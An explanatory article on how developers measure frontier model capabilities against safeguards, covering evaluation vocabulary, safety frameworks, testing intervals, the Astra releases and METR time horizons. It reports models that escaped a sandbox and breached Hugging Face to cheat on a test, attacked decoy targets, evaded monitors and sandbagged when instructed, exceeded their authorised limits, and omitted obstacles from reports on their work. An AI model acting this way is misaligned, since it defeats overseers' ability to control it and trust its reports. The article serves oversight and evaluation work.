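# How safety evaluations track capability growth during frontier model development

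## What is being compared when a model's abilities are set against its safeguards?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any developer can currently build. The skills that make such a model useful can also make it dangerous. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help people attack networks as well as repair them. During development, developers therefore test both what the model can do in fields where its help could cause serious harm, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, computer attacks and the automation of AI research, and how well their safeguards hold that ability back. People who say that safeguards are "keeping up" or "falling behind" are comparing these two measurements, often without saying what unit they are using.

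### How a model comes into being, and who tests it

Development begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. In later training, the developer rewards good answers and completed tasks (reinforcement learning) and teaches the model to refuse some requests. Employees then use the model in their own work before the developer releases it to customers. Throughout training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints.

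*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) groups these steps into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves on. During training, the company relies mostly on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) because it cannot yet fully trust the model's own behavior. Once more people have access, it relies more on that behavior and on the controls built around the model. "Safeguard" therefore means different things at different stages. For example, a half-trained model may have no refusals worth testing but still run in a very secure sandbox.

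The developer tests first and has the fullest access, but also brings in outsiders. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, worked for several months with snapshots of an earlier model, GPT-4o, from different stages of its training. Some developers hire specialist firms. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays anyone who finds a serious way past its filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company has since built an automated attacker that, by the company's own comparison, at least matches the combined findings of the bounty's participants against its biological-weapons filters.

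Governments have testing institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Non-profits also test models, among them METR, which is best known for measuring how long a task AI systems can finish unaided. Outside testing before release mostly happens at the developer's invitation. For instance, when OpenAI was preparing its model Astra in August 2026, it said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's hacking ability (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

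### One example, and the vocabulary it needs

A model might be able to help someone break into a company's network, and its developer might put filters around it to stop that.

A capability evaluation measures the help a model could give. Testers may place the model in a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and record how far into an attack it gets. They may estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Or they may measure uplift, which is how much using the model increases a person's chance of success. Safeguards would interfere with these tests, so testers try to use a safeguards-off model, a version without refusals or filters. They connect it to a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Elicitation is the effort they put into drawing out the model's full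 ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training.

Elicitation matters because a clumsy harness makes a strong model look weak. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. If testers fail to get the model to carry out a break-in, that is some evidence that it can't, but someone else might still succeed.

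A safeguard is a measure that limits what users can obtain from the model or what the model can do unasked, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring or restricted access. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model or its safeguards fail. A technique that gets past the safeguards is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a field, so in the network example it would yield help with most stages of the break-in rather than one careless answer. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a tester obtains the forbidden help. When the model is released, the developer reports test results and safeguards in a system card.

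Tests of a model's abilities and tests of its safeguards can both give misleading results if the model recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or performs below its ability (sandbagging).

### Three distances that share the name "gap"

The filters in the example are meant to stop users with bad intentions. They offer much less protection against a model that attacks a network without being told to. OpenAI disclosed such a case in July 2026. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how OpenAI models in an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the test.

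CSIS uses the Hugging Face case, which involved both dangerous capability and misalignment, to distinguish the two. Misalignment is a model's failure to behave as its developers and users intended. Either problem can occur without the other, since a model that follows instructions may help a criminal, and a misaligned model may be too weak to do damage.

Because there are two routes to harm, "the gap between capability and safeguards" can mean at least three things. OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, illustrates all of them.

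**Distance to the threshold.** A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has decided in advance to require stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its highest threshold for hacking "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

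Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen test material in training (contamination), so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working through this set, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed. In expert-led sessions, it also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to cross the threshold.

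The threshold describes something a model could do in the world, and those scores are evidence for judging whether a model has reached it. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests in advance, and an internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the available evidence. The result is a verdict such as "cannot rule it out" (August) or "meets it" (September), not a measurement of the distance remaining.

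The distance also depends on who is using the model. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate, and an actor's money, skill and equipment to a partly built ladder to which AI adds rungs. In one study it cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage work. A better protocol brings a novice closer to causing harm but can still leave them far from it.

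**Effort to get past the safeguards** is naturally measured in an attacker's hours, money and number of attempts, or by the attack success rate. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of hacking jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%.

That is a large improvement, but a refusal rate on a fixed set of tests is only an indirect measure of the effort needed to defeat the safeguards. It records how often those particular attempts fail, not how long a skilled person would need to find a new one that works, and a real attacker can try more than once. The figure also covers only the model's own refusals, while OpenAI also uses separate classifiers, programs that look for abuse. The full system could be considerably harder to beat than 91.5% suggests, or a single universal jailbreak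 could make the percentage irrelevant.

**Detection of the model's own unauthorised actions.** A model can cause harm through unauthorised actions even without a malicious user. Testers can measure what share of these actions monitors catch, or how long an alert takes. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. The replay was a fairly easy test because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. A separate incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person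 began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

How often a model misbehaves and how reliably a monitor detects misbehavior are different things, though they are easy to confuse. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and planted decoy targets around them to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra's conduct, but it doesn't show whether a monitor would have noticed an attempt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about how much harm to expect from known misalignment and whether other measures would prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

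Because these three quantities have different units, they can move in different directions at once, as they did in Astra's case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that hacking ability passed Critical and resistance to jailbreaks rose, but monitorability fell. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Astra had more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sandbag without detection and sometimes get sabotage tasks past them.

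OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Both points are fair, but a monitor is there for when the model misbehaves, so better behavior does not cancel out a weaker monitor. It does make the monitor's failure less likely to matter, though nobody has measured by how much.

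A claim that "the gap narrowed" with Astra could therefore be true of jailbreaks and false of monitoring. Subtracting 91.5% from a perfect exploit score would be meaningless. The two numbers also come from different set-ups, since OpenAI ran its exploit tests with the wider access it reserves for approved defensive users, not with the default product. Putting ability and safeguards on one scale requires further assumptions about who attacks, how often, and what damage follows.

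### The if-then rule in company frameworks

Companies mostly get around the problem of units with a conditional rule that if a model reaches a certain ability, safeguards of a certain strength must be in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal version. A developer picks a measurable indicator of risk and a measurable indicator of control, and sets a threshold on each. It then models how harm would come about and uses this to show that meeting the control threshold keeps the remaining risk tolerable. If it cannot meet the control threshold, it pauses. For the network example, the rule might be that if the model can break into a well-defended network unaided, expert red-teamers must need at least a set number of hours to get that help past the filters.

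A developer can argue that a model is safe on several grounds. Stelling and colleagues list inability (the model could not do the harm), control (the safeguards would prevent it) and alignment (the model is unlikely to attempt it). Inability is enough until the model reaches the threshold, even if its safeguards are unreliable, but after that the developer needs another argument. In April 2025 OpenAI could still write that its models' limitations had given it confidence in their safety. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in hacking, one level below Critical, and since then its safety case for hacking has had to rest on control and alignment.

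Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks and finds that all include safeguards on release, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight state conditions for halting development.

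Three of the frameworks come up constantly, and their labels do not line up:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework labels abilities. OpenAI uses High for an ability that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical for one that could open a new route without precedent. High calls for safeguards before release, and Critical calls for them during development as well.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally labelled the protections, as AI Safety Levels. In AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI policies, the summary of the 2024 version gives ASL-2 as the standard for the models of that time and ASL-3 for models with higher-risk abilities. In the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), periodic Risk Reports have a chapter of their own and the notes on ASLs are in an appendix.
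- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also labels abilities. Its Critical Capability Levels are those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took countermeasures. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to pick up less extreme risks sooner, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) note in an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*.

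OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have their own definition of "Critical", and an ASL number is not a score for a model's ability.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Aviation is a hard standard for a field this young, as Stelling and colleagues concede, and several companies have revised their frameworks since. Still, when an if-then rule is vague about both its condition and the required response, it is rarely possible to show that a developer has broken it.

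The rules are also changing as models reach the thresholds they set. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, the company was still rewriting it, though Astra may already have reached that level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since proposed a different pairing for the whole industry. It suggests setting capability thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would have to meet criteria focused on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number, but it measures general ability, so a developer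 would still need a hacking test to find out whether the model can break into a network.

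## When are models tested during development, and what does crossing a threshold trigger?

An if-then rule works only if the developer notices in time that a model has met the condition. A model's abilities can change at any stage of development, and thorough testing takes weeks, so developers have to choose when to test.

### Four points at which developers test

During training, developers test checkpoints, mostly with low-effort automated tests, to find out whether a model needs closer study. METR has collected the companies' own descriptions of this testing. Microsoft checks "leading indicators" of ability during pretraining, when pretraining ends and again before release. Meta tests a first checkpoint and works through specific threat scenarios only if the model scores well enough. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes its model is below a threshold if the model does worse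 on public benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have already cleared. These shortcuts save effort, but if the initial test understates a model's abilities, developers don't run the more demanding one.

A checkpoint is also unfinished, so testers have to estimate how much ability later training and better tools will add. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic therefore asked for informal forecasts of how much results would improve before the next full round of tests.

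Testing before internal use matters because employees may give a model access to code and computers that no customer would get. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they review risks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. OpenAI's 2025 framework, as METR quotes it, covers agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that substantially advance the frontier, even if only employees use them.

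Under Anthropic's current policy, if the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly more risk than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The rule covers risks from misalignment and from automated research. The deadline is for publication, so Anthropic may well have tested the model earlier, but it can keep using the model internally for the full 30 days.

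The most thorough tests come before release. OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release, and Google DeepMind assesses the risks of each new frontier model for its first release. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI writes a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and since 2025 it has also written a Safeguards Report on how it will protect a model that has.

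After release, a model can become more dangerous without further training, because people find better prompts and build better tools for it. Microsoft therefore repeats its indicator tests at least every six months. OpenAI reassesses a model if it changes the terms of access, for example by letting customers train the model further or by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Google DeepMind reassesses a model if its performance has improved materially, until the company retires the model or releases a more capable one.

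### From fixed intervals to judgment

In the earliest frameworks, a formula set the interval between tests, measured in effective compute. This measure counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computing power. A model with four times the effective compute of an older one performs as well as the older one would have if trained with four times the computing power.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough, but it set no interval in months. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase would correspond to a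 model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. In October 2024 the company kept the fourfold rule but changed the three-month interval to six months' worth of accumulated improvements. It explained that the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. The forum post *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objects that the new rule was weaker and that a promise to test "routinely" was too vague. Anthropic's reason is still fair, since a hurried test every quarter could easily miss more than a careful one twice a year.

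Effective compute also had problems. Anthropic described measuring it as an open research question. The company had no way to express gains from fine-tuning and better prompting in terms of effective compute, so it counted them in calendar months.

The newer rules tie testing more to events. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies when a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. If the company forecasts severe risk before release, it picks a checkpoint to test. Google DeepMind may test when a pretraining or later training run finishes. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. The South Korean company Naver still uses a formula, testing quarterly or sooner if performance has grown sixfold.

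Event-based triggers can catch a sudden jump in capability that scheduled tests would miss. But someone has to judge that a model has a "plausible chance" of crossing a threshold, or is "significantly more capable", before running the tests that would settle the question. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the company's April 2026 update, criticises it for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

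The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines the two approaches. Developers can sign the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the passages that METR reproduces, signatories agree to run lighter tests at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. They may define these points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computing power it uses to answer, or which tools it can use. Worrying results, monitoring after release or a serious incident can lead to a wider assessment. Signatories must in any case carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the EU market. The Code lets them decide how far apart to space the lighter tests, so a company could comply with quite a long interval if it could justify that interval as appropriate.

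### How much ability can grow between tests

If a model's ability doubles every T months and its developer tests it every D months, its ability grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) between tests.

Estimates of T usually come from time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put their doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about three months. Later estimates from UK AISI and Anthropic were closer to four months.

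If ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 between tests three months apart (2^0.75) and 2.8 between tests six months apart (2^1.5). If it doubles every 89 days, those factors rise to about 2 and 4. Anthropic's change from three months to six therefore lets more growth go untested, even if it made the testing more thorough.

The interval between tests also has to allow for the time testing takes. In 2024, Anthropic aimed to finish its tests and reach a decision within about a month. A developer that tests every six months and needs a month to interpret the results could be relying on seven-month-old information just before its next decision. If capability doubles every four months, the model could be 3.4 times as capable by then.

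Developers can allow for this by setting an early-warning level below the real threshold. If safeguards take a further L months to build, the warning level should be the threshold divided by 2^((D+L)/T). Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months. A developer that tests every six months should set its warning level at 14 hours. If it also needs two months to build safeguards, the warning level falls to 10 hours, a quarter of the threshold. The drawback is that some models will get expensive protections months before they need them.

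Google DeepMind applied this reasoning in its 2024 framework. It planned "early warning evaluations" that a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a Critical Capability Level. This margin equaled the interval between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer and a fourfold testing interval. If both figures refer to effective compute, a model just under the warning level could have four times as much by its next test and still have only two-thirds of what it needed to reach the threshold.

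Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. That uncertainty is also a reason for a generous buffer. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins for this reason, since dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

OpenAI took a different approach in 2023 by letting a forecast alone trigger its rules. In its worked example, researchers discover a much better way of prompting a model and project that the company's next model will reach the Critical level in hacking by the time its training ends in six months. That projection is enough to stop training until safeguards are in place.

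The formula in this example assumes steady growth, but a new prompting method can suddenly raise a model's measured ability. The published doubling times describe the best models released over several years, while a single model may improve in bursts as its developer moves from one kind of training to another. Time horizons also come largely from software tasks, and the ability to attack a network or design a pathogen may not double at the same pace. If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, the real growth since the last test could be larger than the formula suggests. The calculation therefore supports having a margin but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

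### Astra, by date

OpenAI's Astra models are an example of how these rules worked in practice. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in hacking.

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra was not involved in the break-in. During the pause, OpenAI improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems and strengthened its alignment training. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer.

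On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal Astra work that did not meet the company's strengthened controls. On 28 August, the company restarted the large training run it had held back, though some smaller experiments stayed on hold. On 1 September, it declared that Astra met the threshold, and on 3 September it began releasing the model.

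OpenAI deserves some credit for acting before it was certain. Waiting for proof would have left a possibly Critical model in use under weaker controls for another three and a half weeks. But the dates make it hard to tell how much the threshold itself achieved, because OpenAI had done much of the work the declaration required before issuing it. The two-week pause followed a break-in, and the large run restarted four days before the declaration.

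The first Critical model also came less than seven months after the first High one, so a developer testing every six months would have had one planned test in between, or at most two. In OpenAI's 2023 example, the company had six months' notice of Critical. In the actual case, the public had 25 days between "cannot rule out" and "meets it", although OpenAI's staff may have expected it much earlier.

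Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a developer whose model reaches Critical must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. For Astra, OpenAI concluded that those safeguards had to cover both misuse and the model's own unauthorised actions. It trained Astra to refuse more requests, applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered risky, and added monitors that can stop a task partway through. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI accepted that these measures would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including network defence.

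Deciding whether those measures were enough took more judgment than it would have under the original framework. In 2023, OpenAI planned to run the same ability tests on a model with and without its safeguards. It could release the model only if the safeguarded version scored Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that version scored High or below. A model at Critical would therefore have needed safeguards that lowered its measured risk by two levels before release. The 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves more room for expert opinion and disagreement.

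OpenAI also lowered the threshold for Critical. In 2023, one of the two ways a model could qualify was by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". Under the current wording, it needs to do this only in many well-defended critical systems. The new threshold is more cautious because a model can reach it sooner, but the required response has become less precise.

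On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The reported reason was that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. A developer that checked only for capability thresholds could have missed this problem, because it concerned the model's conduct rather than a new level of ability.

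OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes extensively from the system card. The model is Critical in hacking and High in biology and chemistry, and it is the first OpenAI has released that is High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work. A comparison with the shelved GPT-6.1 would better show whether OpenAI had fixed the earlier fault.

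At launch, OpenAI planned to offer the version with fewer hacking refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group. It has also begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology by working through four scenarios in detail. An early-warning level is meant to allow this kind of preparation, so that the company can design safeguards before it needs them. thezvi doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra is already Critical in biology, but isn't confident that it isn't.

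### What companies promise to do if safeguards are not ready

A threshold constrains a developer most when it requires the developer to stop if it can't protect a model. In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve company frameworks had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development.

Companies' promises vary a good deal. Microsoft promises to pause both development and release if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. G42 pauses development only if it can't protect the model from theft, and otherwise restricts release. NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but doesn't specify a trigger. xAI has one of the few numerical rules. To be fit for release, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test. An outsider with access to the questions could check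 a rule like that. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision.

Anthropic used to have one of the more detailed commitments. Under its October 2024 policy, if a model needed stronger protections that were not ready, Anthropic would first try temporary measures, such as blocking certain answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until it had met its higher security standard for preventing theft. Training could then continue even if the safeguards against misuse were unfinished.

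Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause even if its competitors did not. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do together. If one company stops while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the company that stopped loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

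Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it had a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it would hold back until it could make a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model had strong safety measures, Anthropic would delay until its own were at least as good.

"Highly capable" is a demanding condition, met only if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that fell short of this would not trigger either promise, even if it were extremely dangerous in biology. Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it still commits to keeping its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse. If it justifies going ahead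 largely because rivals' models pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve.

Critics objected more to the loss of a firm promise than to the reasoning behind it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the company as "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favor of arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He still prefers openly dropping the promise to quietly breaking it later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, someone at Anthropic replies that the company could always revise its policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The writer also concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalls employees telling him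 more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

The text of the old policy supports the defence, but people outside the company had reason to rely on what its staff told them. Anthropic's argument about competition is much weaker for a short pause than for a long one, in which a developer could lose its place at the frontier. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and released Astra soon afterwards.

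OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are stricter than a general right to match competitors' safeguards. Even so, Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure their risk against one another, standards can fall across the industry without any company appearing to be an outlier.

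The law only partly limits this. Signatories to the EU Code may proceed only if they determine that a model's risks are acceptable, but they define the risk levels themselves. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A developer that deletes a promise to pause from its framework may also remove the basis for a fine.

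## How is dangerous capability measured, and where do the measures run out?

Nobody wants to stage a real event to test whether a model has crossed a threshold such as "carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target", so testers measure something close to the event instead. They can have the model answer exam questions, complete practical tasks on a computer, or work in a simulated network. They can also have specialists judge its work, or test whether volunteers who use it do better than people without it. The later methods in this list are generally slower, more expensive and closer to the harm itself.

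### Questions and written plans

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, describes two question sets that the institute developed privately, one in biology and one in chemistry. Each has more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Specialists with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models overtook the biology specialists in early 2024. By 2025 they scored up to 60% higher than the specialists, which works out to about 61% of the marks.

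A developer can run a question set on every checkpoint, and keeping the questions private limits contamination. But the questions test only knowledge. Someone trying to make a pathogen also needs materials, practical skill and a plan whose steps all work together. A high score is therefore fairly weak evidence of danger, though a low score is better evidence that a model can't help much, if the testers drew out its full ability.

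To get closer to real use, AISI also asks models to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Language models grade each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means it lacks at least one essential component. Automated graders might give high scores to text that merely reads well, so AISI had some protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. Models began writing feasible protocols in late 2024. This test assesses the whole plan, but not whether a person with little training could follow it.

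### Practical tasks on a computer

In an agent task, testers give a model tools and a goal, and a program usually checks whether the model has reached it. These tasks expose failures that a question set would miss. In one AISI test, models had to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could follow general instructions to find the necessary sequences in online databases, but struggled to complete the whole design.

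Hacking tests are often capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI sorts its tasks into four levels of difficulty, and the hardest typically require more than ten years of human experience. No model could complete one of these before April 2025. AISI reports that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Each model had about five runs at a task, with up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per run. Giving every model the same token budget matters because a larger one lets a model try more approaches.

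A capture-the-flag task is a puzzle designed to have a solution, but a real attacker must decide what to attack, link several weaknesses together and avoid being noticed. David Slater, co-founder of the testing company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that current tests cover only the fundamentals and are very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

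### Measuring ability in human time

A score of 73% means little outside its test, because another set of tasks could be much easier or harder. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by using human working time as a common scale. METR has people do the tasks and records or estimates how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rates.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

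p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log2 h − log2 t)))

In this formula, p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses base-2 logarithms, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

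To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. The exponential term must then equal 1/4, so:

b × (log2 h − log2 t) = ln 4

log2 t = log2 h − (ln 4) / b

t = h × 2^(−(ln 4) / b)

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its odds of success therefore fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over about 3.4 doublings of task length, or by about a third with each doubling.

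The choice between the 50% and 80% horizons can change how much improvement appears from one model to the next. For GPT-5, released a few months before Opus 4.5, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), which gives a slope of about 0.56. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. Opus 4.5 could do much longer tasks than GPT-5 but was hardly more reliable on short ones.

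For dangerous uses, the longer tasks that a model completes only some of the time may matter more. A company that wants to hand over its research to a model needs reliability, but a criminal who can try again may be content with one success in five. The same formula gives Opus 4.5 a one-in-five chance of completing tasks of about 52 hours. This is an extrapolation, because METR had hardly any tasks of that length to check it against.

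METR's tasks also differ from most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, repeats several differences that METR lists: a program can score every task, no other people or AI systems are involved, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks punish mistakes. He also objects that the human completion times came from a small and unrepresentative group of METR's peers. If those people were slow, every horizon is too long. A constant error would leave the doubling time unchanged, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single value.

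### How fast the horizon grows

Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period and the tasks. METR estimates 196 days for the whole series since 2019, more than twice its estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024. METR did not re-measure the oldest models on the larger set of tasks, so it combined their old results with the new ones. The long-run doubling time was the same as before.

AISI estimated in 2025 that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. By May 2026, it had found that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. In November, METR's newest data gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

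These differences are large when compounded over a year. A horizon that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold, one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 10-fold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

### When the tasks are too short

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks used in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less.

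According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap of about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The estimate therefore doesn't help much in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold this quarter or will do so next year.

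METR warned in May 2026 on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher doubted that colleagues could create enough new software tasks to measure true horizons through the end of the year, and guessed that those horizons would exceed 100 hours by then.

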